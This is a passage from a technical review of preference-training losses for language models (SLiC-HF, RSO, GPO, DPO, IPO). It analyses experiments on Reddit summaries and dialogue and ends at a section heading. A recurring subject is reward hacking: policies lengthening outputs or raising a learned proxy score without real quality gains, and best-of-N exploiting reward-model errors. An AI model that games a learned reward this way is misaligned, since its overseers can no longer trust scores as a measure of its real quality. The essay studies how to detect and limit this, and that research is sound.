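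The earlier work, *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022), used no human preferences. A 500-million-parameter model generated several outputs for each input, and the hinge loss trained it to favour those most similar to the human-written text. On four summarisation datasets, the hinge loss with no regulariser improved ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, by 3.48% over the fine-tuned model. Adding a cross-entropy term raised the gain to 4.06%, and adding a KL term instead raised it to 4.09%. The paper's final recipe used the KL term.

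This is weak evidence that the two regularisers are interchangeable in preference training. The unregularised loss already achieved 85% of the gain, which left little room for a difference between regularisers to show. Ranking outputs by their similarity to human-written text also keeps the policy close to that text, which human preferences do not necessarily do.

The KL term in the 2022 work also differs from the PPO penalty in that it compares the trained and fine-tuned models token by token along the human-written target, whereas the PPO penalty applies to text the policy generates. Neither of the 2022 regularisers measures how the policy's own output has changed. Suppose a policy samples from the SFT model's distribution 90% of the time and otherwise produces one long, strange text with a log-likelihood of −100 under the SFT model. The probability of every target summary falls by a tenth,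 so the cross-entropy rises by only 0.1 nats, while the KL divergence over the policy's own samples is about 9.7 nats.

Cross-entropy can still prevent a failure. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses and one labelled pair, in which a beats b. DPO's loss is lowest when b has probability zero, but it doesn't determine how the rest is split between a and the unlabelled response c, so c may get half the probability even if it is the worst of the three. Adding −log π(a) to the loss moves all the probability to a. SLiC-HF's hinge also fails to constrain c. It is zero when a, b and c have probabilities of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96, and only a cross-entropy term on a would then move probability away from c.

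They also prove that a loss of this kind limits over-optimisation, in the sense that the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. However, their method adds the SFT term to DPO and keeps the reference, so the proof supports using cross-entropy alongside the reference, not in place of it. SLiC-HF's experiments varied the term's target text but did not include a run without the term. When Liu and colleagues at Google later varied its weight from 0 to 500 on sampled pairs, the win rates hardly changed.

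### Two sources of pairs

The experiments used Reddit TL;DR, a collection of forum posts summarized by their writers. Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy, Google's 770-million-parameter T5-large, on 117,000 posts. They then built preference pairs in two ways.

Direct training used the 64,000 human comparisons from the OpenAI project. Stiennon and colleagues had taken the compared summaries from their own supervised and reinforcement-learning policies, various baselines and the human-written originals, and none came from T5-large.

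Sample-and-rank built training pairs from the policy's own outputs. The SFT model wrote eight summaries of each post, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model compared them in a knockout tournament. Each of the seven matches produced one training pair. The ranking model was trained on the same human comparisons and agreed with the human label on 73.23% of validation pairs. A variant instead used a reward model that scores one summary at a time, which had 71.34% agreement.

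The main metric, the ranker win rate, is the percentage of posts for which the ranking model ranks the policy's summary above the human-written one.

| Summaries from | Mean length (words) | Ranker win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 27.11 | 50% |
| SFT model | 23.57 | 44.96% |
| More SFT, on preferred summaries | 31.22 | 51.65% |
| More SFT, on the best of eight samples | 28.26 | 65.43% |
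| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.03 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank with reward model | 38.44 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank with ranking model | 37.96 | 86.21% |

All three SLiC-HF rows use the human-written summary as the cross-entropy target. Using the best-ranked sample instead made little difference.

Both data sources produced large gains and much longer summaries. Imitation explains only part of the extra length. The model trained only to copy the preferred summaries wrote 31 words on average, while the model trained directly on the same summaries, with the rejected ones as contrast, wrote 41.

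Sample-and-rank's 3.3-point lead over direct training is hard to interpret because the same ranking model labelled the sample-and-rank training pairs and judged the results. The lead disappears when the reward model labels the pairs instead. Zhao and colleagues attribute this difference to the ranking model's higher accuracy, but the same pattern would appear if the policy had learned the ranking model's particular biases.

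One of those tastes may be for longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for human raters. The SLiC-HF ranking model learned from the same pool of comparisons as that reward model. On other datasets, *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that PPO with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the gains in simulated preference from a learned reward.

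But length does not fully explain the win rates. An 11-billion-parameter policy reached a ranker win rate of 96.10% with slightly shorter summaries, averaging 36.90 words. Rafailov and colleagues later found that, with losses that include the reference policy, weaker models extrapolate along length much more than stronger ones. Drawing 64 samples per post instead of eight lengthened the small policy's summaries to 40.53 words and raised its win rate by only 0.2 points.

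### Human judgements and the comparison with PPO

Zhao and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare four summaries of each of 100 posts. The workers chose the sample-and-rank summary as best for 73% of posts, the human-written one for 13%, and those from the SFT model and the model with further fine-tuning for 5% each. Average quality on a five-point scale was 3.82 for the sample-and-rank summaries and 3.17 for the human-written ones. The sample-and-rank summaries kept their advantage in comparisons between summaries of similar length relative to the human-written one.

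The SLiC-HF paper compared its method with PPO using the published outputs of OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter policy. Sample-and-rank with the ranking model won 66% to 34%, a statistically significant difference, but its summaries averaged 36.9 words, compared with 33.0 for PPO. Sample-and-rank with the reward model won 56% to 44%, which was not significant, and its summaries averaged 38.4 words. After controlling for length, the SLiC-HF and PPO policies performed about equally well.

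A policy with no reference in its loss therefore matched one that had a KL penalty and about eight times as many parameters. This is good evidence that training can work without the reference in some conditions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the two systems also differ in architecture, training algorithm and the model that supplied the preference signal. The human raters judged only sample-and-rank policies, so the evidence for the direct variant's quality comes from the ranking model.

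### Summaries that kept growing

During direct training, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer, whereas sample-and-rank converged. Zhao and colleagues would have had no reason to stop direct training based on the loss alone. They used the ranking model to pick the checkpoint that scored 82.92%, while the growth in length was still moderate. The main attraction of direct training is that it needs no ranking model, but this result depended on one with 14 times as many parameters as the policy.

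This is a warning sign of reward hacking but does not establish it. Zhao and colleagues report no quality scores for the later checkpoints, so it is unclear whether the summaries also got worse as they got longer.

The SLiC-HF paper hypothesises that direct training is vulnerable when the training responses are unlike the model's own. The loss compares two summaries that T5-large would seldom write, so its effect on the summaries the model does write depends on generalisation. If the preferred summaries tend to be longer, the policy can learn to prefer length in general, and no pair contains one of its own rambling outputs as the rejected response. With sample-and-rank, the pairs do include the SFT model's typical faults.

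The sample-and-rank runs support this explanation, because they also lacked the reference and still converged. A later experiment with DPO supports it too. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR comparisons with the reference in the loss. Preferred summaries in that dataset average 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2, yet the DPO policy's answers were about twice as long on average. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's responses, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on responses the policy generated. Pairs from other models can thus lead to runaway length even when the loss contains the reference.

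The missing reference could still have contributed to the longer outputs. Longer text tends to have lower raw likelihood, so a reference-free hinge has to push harder on pairs where the longer summary won. In this dataset, the preferred summaries are longer on average. Park and colleagues also found that a smaller β produced longer outputs, which suggests that a weaker constraint toward the reference increases length. But β also sets the scale of the loss in DPO, so the weaker constraint may not be the only cause.

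The reference also matters less when the summaries are the policy's own samples. The SFT model assigns high likelihood to summaries it generated, so two of them will usually differ less in log-likelihood than two summaries from unfamiliar models. Suppose the SFT model's average negative log-likelihood is 0.5 nats per token on its own text and 1.5 on other models' text. A ten-token difference in length then shifts u_ref by 5 nats in the first case and 15 in the second. Normalisation subtracts u_ref, so omitting it does less damage on the model's own samples. The convergence of sample-and-rank therefore fits both explanations.

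The two methods also used different labels. Direct training had 64,000 judgements from many people, on a task where even the OpenAI researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Sample-and-rank could use roughly 800,000 pairs labelled by a single model. Because the hinge loss gives every misordered pair full weight, conflicting human labels could have kept the model changing long after training on more consistent labels would have converged.

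Separating these causes would require training on the human comparisons twice, with and without the reference in the hinge loss, and keeping everything else the same. If summaries kept getting longer only in the run without the reference, the missing reference would be the cause; if they did so in both runs, the data would be the more likely cause. SLiC-HF has no such pair of runs, because all of its hinge losses use raw likelihoods. In the RSO paper, which all six SLiC-HF authors co-wrote, Liu and colleagues trained with both versions of the hinge loss on each source of pairs.

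## The RSO experiment: hinge loss with and without the reference policy

Liu and colleagues at Google released the RSO (statistical rejection sampling optimisation) paper in September 2023 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024. The paper is mainly about how to choose training pairs, and the finding about reward hacking is a side result that takes up a sentence or two.

### Preference losses as classifiers

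Liu and colleagues treat preference training as a classification problem, in which the classifier predicts which of two responses to a prompt the rater preferred. Its score for the pair is γ(u − u_ref), which is proportional to the difference between the two implicit rewards. Putting this score through a sigmoid and maximising the likelihood of the labels is logistic regression, and it gives DPO's loss. Unlike ordinary logistic regression, this version has no constant term, because swapping the two responses has to reverse the prediction, so two equally good responses must each have a probability of one half of being preferred.

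A support vector machine uses the hinge loss instead. SLiC-HF also uses the hinge loss, but its score, γu, is not a difference in implicit reward, so Liu and colleagues call it "almost" equivalent to a support vector machine. Their hinge-norm loss fixes this by replacing u with u − u_ref. The fix follows from the algebra if the aim is to find the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. The experiments test whether it also produces better text.

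### Rejection sampling with a learned reward

Human preference datasets usually contain responses from models other than the one in training. Liu and colleagues argue that the pairs should come from the policy that training aims for, π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z. They say maximum likelihood requires this, but logistic regression with a correctly specified model recovers the right answer from any sufficiently varied inputs. A better reason is coverage, since a real policy can't fit every pair, and its errors matter most on the responses it will produce after training.

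Nobody can sample from the target policy directly before training it, so RSO filters samples from the SFT model:

1. The SFT model writes 64 candidate responses to a prompt.
2. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model compares each candidate with a baseline, which is a randomly chosen response from the SFT model. If the candidate's estimated chance of winning is p, its reward is ln(p/(1 − p)).
3. The algorithm goes through the candidates and accepts each one with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among those not yet accepted.
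4. It removes the accepted candidates, recomputes r_max and repeats the pass until it has eight responses.
5. These eight form four pairs, and the ranking model labels each pair.

The acceptance rule works because a response y is sampled as a candidate with probability π_ref(y) and accepted with probability proportional to exp(r/β). The accepted responses therefore follow a distribution proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r/β), which is the target policy. Subtracting r_max keeps the acceptance probability at or below one and guarantees that every pass accepts at least one response. The sum Z(x) cancels, as it does in DPO. The match to the target policy is exact only as the number of candidates goes to infinity.

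Suppose three candidates have chances of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50 of beating the baseline. Their rewards are then 2, 1 and 0, and their acceptance probabilities in the first pass are:

| β | Reward 2 | Reward 1 | Reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 (RSO's default) | 1 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.000000002 | practically 0 |

β therefore sets how far the choice of pairs relies on the ranking model. As β grows, the accepted responses become ordinary SFT samples. As β approaches zero, the algorithm keeps only the eight responses with the highest rewards, or the single best one if it needs only one, which is best-of-N. Liu and colleagues recommend a small β when the reward model is accurate and robust, and a larger one otherwise.

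Later theory supports this caution about small β. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when N is large, because more candidates mean more chances to find one that the reward model badly overrates. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with N and then fell. Their remedy also uses rejection sampling, but with a χ² penalty, which grows with the ratio π/π_ref rather than its logarithm. It therefore restrains rare, overrated responses more strongly than RSO's KL-based rule, and its guarantee doesn't carry over to RSO. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that best-of-N remains open to reward hacking when performance is measured by win rate, as in the RSO paper. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in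 Large Language Models* (2025) studies a soft version of best-of-N with an adjustable parameter much like β. If the learned reward always conflicts with the true one, the best setting returns the reference policy unchanged.

RSO's 64 candidates limit its exposure to this problem. Gao and colleagues calculate the KL divergence between best-of-n and the policy it samples from as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 3.2 nats for n = 64. Their experiments went up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

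Liu and colleagues tried β at 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on summaries and got the highest win rate at 0.5. They infer that the reward model's quality is limited, so training should not rely on it completely. But the same ranking model was used to measure the win rate in this test, so a low win rate is not evidence of that model's errors. A simpler explanation is that the eight highest-rewarded responses all score about the same under the ranking model, so pairs made from them have little contrast to learn from.

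The default settings also don't quite match the theory. With β = 0.5, a reward difference of one unit changes the log-odds of two responses in the target policy by 2 nats. With γ = 0.05, the sigmoid loss is lowest when the same difference changes them by 20 nats, assuming that labels follow the ranking model's own probabilities. Liu and colleagues allow for a different scale by assuming a flatter relation between reward and preference, σ((γ/β)Δr), where Δr is the difference in reward. At their settings, a difference of one unit would then give a preference probability of only 52.5%, but they computed the rewards assuming it gives 73%. The loss's optimum is therefore much further from the SFT model than the policy that supplies the pairs is, and in practice training has to stop before reaching it.

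### Three losses and three sources of pairs

The main experiment tested three losses on three sources of pairs, giving nine settings. The losses were sigmoid-norm (DPO's loss), hinge and hinge-norm. The sources were the original human comparisons ("direct"), pairs of ordinary SFT samples, and pairs from RSO's rejection sampling. The same ranking model labeled the pairs in the second and third sources. Both of these sources kept eight of 64 candidates per prompt, so they differ only in whether the choice of eight was random or depended on reward.

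The policy in all nine settings was T5-large, as in SLiC-HF. The two main tasks were Reddit TL;DR and AnthropicHH. AnthropicHH contains conversations between people and an AI assistant, each ending with two alternative responses and a label for the preferred one. Liu and colleagues used its helpfulness subset and fine-tuned the SFT model on the preferred responses.

Liu and colleagues describe the plain hinge on SFT samples as nearly the same as the original SLiC-HF, except that it has no cross-entropy term and uses only the first round of the knockout tournament. A third difference is the target margin, which is 20 nats here and 1 in the original, so the plain hinge keeps increasing a pair's margin for much longer. They had tried scales of 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5 and found 0.05 best, but that test used rejection-sampled pairs and measured success with the ranking model. They don't report a separate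 search for direct data, where the plain hinge later did worst according to the judge.

Three automatic measures compare the policy's response with the SFT target, which for TL;DR is the human-written summary:

- The proxy reward is the win rate according to the 11-billion-parameter ranking model, the same one that labels the sampled pairs.
- The gold reward is the win rate according to PaLM 2-S, a Google language model that Liu and colleagues trained on the same human comparisons as the ranking model. It agreed with human labels on 76.07% of validation pairs for summaries and 70.18% for dialogue.
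- The judge is the larger PaLM 2-L, without training on these comparisons. It reads a few worked examples and then gives eight verdicts on each pair of responses, four of them with the order reversed to cancel any bias towards one position.

The judge can also declare a tie, so its percentages run lower than the other two. Only differences between policies are comparable across measures.

### Results on Reddit summaries

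| Pairs | Loss | Proxy reward (%) | Gold reward (%) | Judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Sigmoid-norm | 84.35 | 76.09 | 67.72 |
| Direct | Hinge | 86.92 | 79.76 | 60.54 |
| Direct | Hinge-norm | 83.93 | 76.43 | 66.63 |
| SFT samples | Sigmoid-norm | 88.63 | 78.14 | 69.02 |
| SFT samples | Hinge | 90.15 | 80.19 | 67.34 |
| SFT samples | Hinge-norm | 88.04 | 76.57 | 68.46 |
| Rejection-sampled | Sigmoid-norm | 92.37 | 82.22 | 71.86 |
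| Rejection-sampled | Hinge | 93.36 | 84.40 | 69.26 |
| Rejection-sampled | Hinge-norm | 92.80 | 83.45 | 70.84 |

The evidence for reward hacking comes mainly from the direct rows. There, dropping the reference policy from the hinge loss raised the proxy reward by 3.0 points but lowered the judge's score by 6.1. The gap in the judge's score was smaller when the pairs came from SFT samples (1.1 points) or rejection sampling (1.6 points).

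The RSO table has no error bars, but *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same lead author and almost the same set-up, reports 95% intervals of about ±1.2 points for the judge's scores on TL;DR. If two such scores are treated as independent, the interval for their difference is about ±1.7 points. The 6.1-point gap is far outside that range, while the gaps of 1.1 and 1.6 are inside it. The judge's scores also vary a little for other reasons. The sigmoid-norm policy trained on SFT samples appears in two of the RSO paper's tables with an identical proxy reward of 88.63, but with judge scores of 69.02 and 68.51. Each setting seems to have had a single training run, so none of these figures cover variation between runs, which could be larger.

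The proxy reward has narrower intervals, about ±0.8 in *LiPO*. The plain hinge's lead of 2.1 points on SFT samples is therefore probably real, but its lead of 0.6 with rejection sampling could easily be due to chance. Only the direct data show a clear rise in the proxy together with a clear drop in the judge's score.

The two reference-normalised losses differ much less. According to the judge, sigmoid-norm is ahead of hinge-norm by 0.6 to 1.1 points on all three sources. In *LiPO*, which trained on all pairs from lists of eight responses, they nearly tied on TL;DR, at 67.09 and 67.16. *LiPO* gives a measure of the noise, but it does not replicate the plain hinge result because it did not test that loss.

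### Human ratings

Liu and colleagues also hired 47 raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each rater saw three responses to a prompt, one from each of three policies trained with the same loss on the three different sources of pairs. The rater scored the quality of each response from 1 to 5 and chose the best. Three people rated every item.

| Task | Pairs | Sigmoid-norm: chosen, quality | Hinge-norm: chosen, quality |
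|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Direct | 21%, 3.84 | 21%, 3.80 |
| TL;DR | SFT samples | 10%, 3.74 | 11%, 3.68 |
| TL;DR | Rejection-sampled | 48%, 4.02 | 46%, 3.97 |
| AnthropicHH | Direct | 15%, 3.04 | 13%, 3.33 |
| AnthropicHH | SFT samples | 22%, 3.21 | 22%, 3.56 |
| AnthropicHH | Rejection-sampled | 31%, 3.37 | 33%, 3.60 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the two losses perform about equally well, which is a fair reading. The raters never saw a sigmoid-norm response next to a hinge-norm one, so the percentages compare only sources of pairs. The quality scores, which allow a rough comparison of the losses, are slightly higher for sigmoid-norm on summaries and for hinge-norm on dialogue, whereas the judge preferred sigmoid-norm on both.

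This evaluation included no policy trained with the reference-free hinge loss. The SLiC-HF raters judged only policies trained on sampled pairs, so neither paper has human ratings for the policy the claim is about, which was trained on human comparisons with the reference-free hinge loss.

On TL;DR, human raters chose the summaries from direct training about twice as often as those from SFT samples, with both losses. The proxy, the gold model and the judge all scored the summaries from SFT samples higher, the judge by 1.3 and 1.8 points. A difference of one or two points in the judge's score is therefore a poor guide to what people prefer, though a difference of six points is stronger evidence.

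### How strong is the case for reward hacking?

The gold reward was meant to detect this problem, but like the proxy it scored the plain hinge above hinge-norm, by 3.3 points on direct data, 3.6 on SFT samples and 1.0 with rejection sampling. If the plain hinge had only exploited quirks of one ranking model, a second model with different weights and a different architecture should not have given its summaries as large an advantage.

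However, the "gold" model is a weaker standard here than in Gao et al., which the paper cites for the method. Gao et al. used the gold model to label the proxy's training data, so any disagreement between the two was the proxy's error. In RSO, both reward models learned from the same human comparisons, so both can learn any misleading pattern in that data. Agreement between them therefore rules out only errors specific to the proxy.

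Liu and colleagues attribute the hacking to the hinge loss relying too much on the reward function and ignoring the SFT policy. This can't be literally true of direct training, where people supplied the labels and the loss didn't use the reward model. Yet the gap was largest in direct training and nearly disappeared when the labels came from the ranking model.

A shared pattern in the data would be a better explanation. The policy and both reward models were trained on the same comparisons, so they could all have learned to give too much weight to the same superficial features. Without a reference policy in its loss, the policy might then produce more of those features, and both reward models would give its responses higher scores. This would still be reward hacking in the broad sense, because a learned score would have risen without a matching rise in quality, even though the policy never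 trained on that score.

Length is the obvious candidate. In SLiC-HF, training directly with the reference-free hinge loss had already produced longer and longer summaries, but Liu and colleagues do not report the length of their policies' summaries. The judge's instructions for TL;DR contain five worked examples, and two of them give conciseness as a reason for preferring the winning summary. In the human comparisons, preferred summaries are slightly longer than rejected ones. The reward models could therefore have learned to favour length from the comparisons, while the judge learned to penalise it from its examples.

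The 6.1 points could mean either that the plain hinge produced padded summaries that people would also dislike, or that the judge marked down longer summaries that people would have found more informative. The worked examples don't show which is right, since one of the other winners is clearly the longer summary of its pair. Comparing summaries of equal length, or having people rate the plain hinge's summaries, could settle the question.

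Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward from each run, which further complicates the comparison. If a run had started to exploit the proxy, this rule would tend to select a checkpoint where the exploitation was already advanced, even though another checkpoint from the same run might have done better with the judge. The rule applied to all nine settings, but it would most hurt the results of a loss prone to reward hacking.

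The results also cover only the end of training, and showing over-optimisation would require measurements at several points in a run. The table has no judge score for the SFT model, so we can't tell whether the plain hinge loss made summaries worse than the SFT model's or improved them less than hinge-norm did.

The proxy reward can also rise without a real improvement in the judge's score when the loss includes the reference policy. In a separate test with sigmoid-norm on SFT samples, adding the later rounds of the knockout tournament raised the proxy reward from 88.63 to 90.69, while the judge's score moved only from 68.51 to 68.57. On rejection-sampled pairs, the tournament raised the proxy reward by one point and the judge's score fell slightly. These mismatches are much smaller than the one on direct data, and the judge's score did not meaningfully drop.

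*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes some of these ambiguities by scoring each response twice, once with the model used in training and once with a panel of three models from different companies, which must agree unanimously. The paper treats the panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. Both scorings use the same prompts, criteria and method of adding up the scores, so a gap between them has to come from the model doing the scoring. In RSO, by contrast, the proxy and the judge differ in their training data, instructions and treatment of ties as well as in the underlying model, and any of these could contribute to the gap.

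### Dialogue and news articles

On AnthropicHH, the plain hinge did worse than hinge-norm on every measure:

| Pairs | Hinge: proxy, gold, judge | Hinge-norm: proxy, gold, judge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 35.95, 27.56, 15.69 | 49.55, 37.23, 22.89 |
| SFT samples | 80.82, 54.55, 30.66 | 82.40, 56.55, 35.96 |
| Rejection-sampled | 82.21, 55.22, 32.56 | 84.44, 57.75, 38.58 |

This is evidence for keeping the reference, but it does not fit the pattern of reward hacking, which requires a high learned score. The reference-free loss trained a worse policy. The judge's gaps of 7.2, 5.3 and 6.0 points are about as large with sampled pairs as with direct ones. The reference was therefore still needed on this task after switching to the model's own samples, although the TL;DR results might suggest otherwise.

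One possible cause is that the SFT model had already been trained on the preferred responses. This raises their likelihood under the reference policy, so some pairs would be past or close to the 20-nat margin before preference training began, leaving the reference-free hinge loss little to learn from them. Dialogue responses can also differ widely in length, which makes raw likelihoods a noisier basis for comparison. The paper tests neither explanation.

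Length bias in the judge is less of a worry here, or at least it would work in the other direction. The three worked examples for dialogue all favour the longer response, and their explanations praise fuller answers. If the plain hinge had lengthened its answers as it did in SLiC-HF, this judge probably wouldn't have penalised it for that.

Sigmoid-norm had the best judge score on AnthropicHH with every source of pairs, 1.1 to 3.6 points ahead of hinge-norm. *LiPO* found a similar lead of 2.7 points on this task, with intervals of ±1.0 on each score. Human quality scores were higher for hinge-norm, so this may be another case where the judge and people disagree.

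Liu and colleagues also tested how well policies trained on Reddit posts summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The policies had no access to news summaries or to preferences about them.

| Pairs | Hinge: proxy, judge | Hinge-norm: proxy, judge | Sigmoid-norm: proxy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 64.18, 33.63 | 60.04, 33.91 | 61.31, 37.36 |
| SFT samples | 67.16, 33.21 | 61.77, 40.63 | 62.72, 38.63 |
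| Rejection-sampled | 71.62, 35.46 | 69.82, 42.18 | 69.38, 39.71 |

The plain hinge again had the highest proxy reward with all three sources, but the judge's gap between it and hinge-norm now follows the opposite pattern. The gap is only 0.3 points on direct data and rises to 7.4 and 6.7 when the ranking model labels sampled pairs. These last two results fit the paper's explanation better than the TL;DR results, since the reward model did shape the training here. They also count against the idea that sampled pairs fix the problem, since a policy can look sound on the kind of prompt it trained on and still have learned something that fails on other prompts.

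In the news results on direct data, the shape of the loss seems to matter more than the reference policy. The two hinge losses get almost the same score from the judge, and sigmoid-norm scores more than three points higher than both. The sigmoid has no general advantage, though, because hinge-norm overtakes sigmoid-norm with sampled pairs.

Across the three tasks and three sources, hinge-norm scored higher than the plain hinge with the judge in all nine comparisons, but by widely varying margins. With the proxy, the plain hinge scored higher in six. Using the reference policy therefore improved the judge's scores more consistently than dropping it led to reward hacking, which is clear in three comparisons: direct training on TL;DR and the two news results with sampled pairs.

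### The cross-entropy term and the missing sigmoid loss

The plain hinge in RSO may have failed because it lacked SLiC-HF's cross-entropy term, rather than because it lacked a reference policy. Liu and colleagues tested this on TL;DR in an appendix by adding the term back with weights of 0.5, 5, 50 and 500. The judge's score rose from 67.34 without the term to at most 67.84, at a weight of 50, and the proxy reward never moved by more than 0.7 points. They concluded that the term was not worth keeping. But the scores without the term are those of the plain hinge on SFT samples, so the test used sampled pairs, where the gap to hinge-norm was only 1.1 points. The test therefore provides little evidence about direct training, where the gap was six points.

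The result for the largest weight is also puzzling. With a 20-nat margin, the hinge term starts at around 20 on a typical pair. At a weight of 500, a rise of 0.04 nats in the cross-entropy would cancel the entire gain from reducing the hinge term to zero, so the policy should have stayed close to its cross-entropy optimum. Yet it reached a proxy reward of 90.06, whereas RAFT, one of the paper's baselines, which trains by cross-entropy alone on the best sampled response, reached only 74.84. Perhaps the code scaled the two terms differently from the formula, in which case the test covered a narrower range of regularisation than the weights imply.

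The experiment did not test a sigmoid loss without the reference policy, the fourth combination of loss shape and reference. Comparing hinge with hinge-norm shows the effect of the reference under the hinge loss, and comparing hinge-norm with sigmoid-norm shows the effect of the loss shape when the reference is present. Neither comparison can show whether the effect of removing the reference depends on the loss shape. A reference-free sigmoid loss might have lost the same six points on direct data, which would mean the hinge shape did not contribute to the drop. It might also have lost more, because its gradient stays nonzero on pairs whose margin is already large enough to make the hinge loss zero.

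Liu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with an 11-billion-parameter policy, but only for sigmoid-norm, so all the evidence about the plain hinge comes from a 770-million-parameter model. A larger policy might have shown a smaller gap, since Rafailov and colleagues found stronger length extrapolation in small models.

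## Generalized Preference Optimization: different loss shapes with the reference policy kept

RSO compared the hinge and sigmoid losses at a single scale, γ = 0.05, so any gap between them could come from the shape of the loss or from a scale that suits one shape better. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied both the shape and the scale. Their framework, generalized preference optimization (GPO), keeps the reference policy in every loss, so their experiments isolate the effect of shape.

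### One family of losses

A GPO loss applies a function f to z = βρ, where ρ = u − u_ref is the reference-normalised difference. As in DPO, β is both the scale and the KL strength. The function should be convex and slope downwards at zero, so that training starts by making the preferred response more likely relative to the other one. Many such functions are known from research on classifiers, and three of them were already in use for preference training.

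| Loss | f(z) | Preference method before GPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | log(1 + exp(−z)) | DPO |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | hinge-norm |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO |
| Exponential | exp(−z) | none |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | none |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(z))² | none |

The Savage loss doesn't strictly belong in the GPO family, because it levels off at 1 on badly misordered pairs, which a decreasing convex function can't do. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a wider family that includes GPO as a special case and allows quasi-convex functions, which can level off in this way.

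*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduces IPO (identity preference optimisation). IPO replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with a response's average chance of beating a response from the source of the data, and maximises that win rate minus a KL penalty of strength τ. Each labelled pair enters the loss twice, once in each order. The target for ρ is 1/τ when the winner is first and 0 when the loser is first, so the total squared error is smallest halfway between, at ρ = 1/(2τ). The GPO version sets the target at 1/β, so β equals 2τ, and reported settings for IPO can differ by a factor of two for this reason alone.

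### The equivalence theorem

Tang and colleagues prove that minimising the GPO loss directly gives the same policy as first fitting a reward model by applying f to differences in reward, then finding the policy that maximises this reward minus β times the KL divergence. The proof uses the fact that every policy π defines a reward, β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant. Substituting this reward into the reward model's loss gives the GPO loss. DPO's ability to skip the separate reward model therefore doesn't depend on the sigmoid.

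The theorem holds however good or bad the fitted reward is. With the sigmoid loss and Bradley-Terry preferences, the fitted reward equals the true reward up to a constant. With the squared loss and any preferences, it is the average win rate. With the hinge loss, two unequal responses in the earlier three-response example get the same fitted reward, and this tie carries over to the policy.

The theorem also needs a minimiser to exist. Azar and colleagues include this condition in their version, which covers the sigmoid, to exclude cases where the best reward is infinite. Those cases are normal with one label per pair and a flexible model. The two procedures can then behave differently in practice. If reward-model training stops before the rewards diverge, they remain finite, and the KL penalty in the second stage can limit how far the policy moves. Azar and colleagues suggest that this underfitting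 keeps RLHF policies close to the reference, and that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model.

A further assumption is that the policy can express any reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example where it can't. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy makes them equally likely. The policy has a single parameter θ and assigns the responses logits of θ, −θ and 0, so raising the first response's logit lowers the second's. If almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO increases θ because raters prefer the first. The second response, which is the best, becomes less likely, and the average reward drops below its starting value.

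RLHF with the true reward would decrease θ instead. The resulting policy's average reward can't fall below the reference's, because staying at the reference is always an option and incurs no penalty. Gopalan and colleagues analyze the sigmoid, but in this example, training with any f that slopes down at zero takes the same first step. A language model has billions of parameters rather than one, but it also has far more possible responses than parameters.

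The theorem does not require Bradley-Terry preferences, but the policy still gives each response one score. Suppose raters prefer B to A 60% of the time, C to B 70% of the time and C to A 70% of the time. The ranking is consistent, but differences between scores can't match all three log-odds, because 0.41 + 0.85 is not 0.85. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this mismatch over all triples of responses. They prove that a larger network can't remove the excess loss the mismatch causes, for the sigmoid loss and under some conditions on how extreme the preferences and scores can be.

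### Close to the reference

When the policy has barely moved, a Taylor expansion splits the average loss into three parts:

E[f(βρ)] ≈ f(0) + f′(0) β E[ρ] + ½ f″(0) β² E[ρ²]

The averages run over the pairs in the dataset. Since f′(0) is negative, the second term falls as the policy favours preferred responses. The third term grows as ρ moves away from zero in either direction, so it penalises the policy for moving away from the reference.

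Completing the square turns the sum into a squared loss with strength β·f″(0)/|f′(0)|. The ratio f″(0)/|f′(0)| is 1 for the squared, truncated quadratic and exponential losses, and ½ for the sigmoid and Savage losses. DPO uses the sigmoid loss, so near the start of training, DPO with β = 2 behaves like the squared loss with β = 1.

The ratio is 0 for the hinge. Its graph is a straight line until z = 1, so the expansion contains the preference term but no penalty. Tang and colleagues say the expansion doesn't work for the hinge because the function isn't smooth. More precisely, the expansion is exact up to z = 1, but the hinge restrains the policy only through the corner at that point, which the derivatives at zero don't reflect. Someone who relied on the expansion would expect the hinge to hold the policy back less than any other loss in the table.

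### Tails

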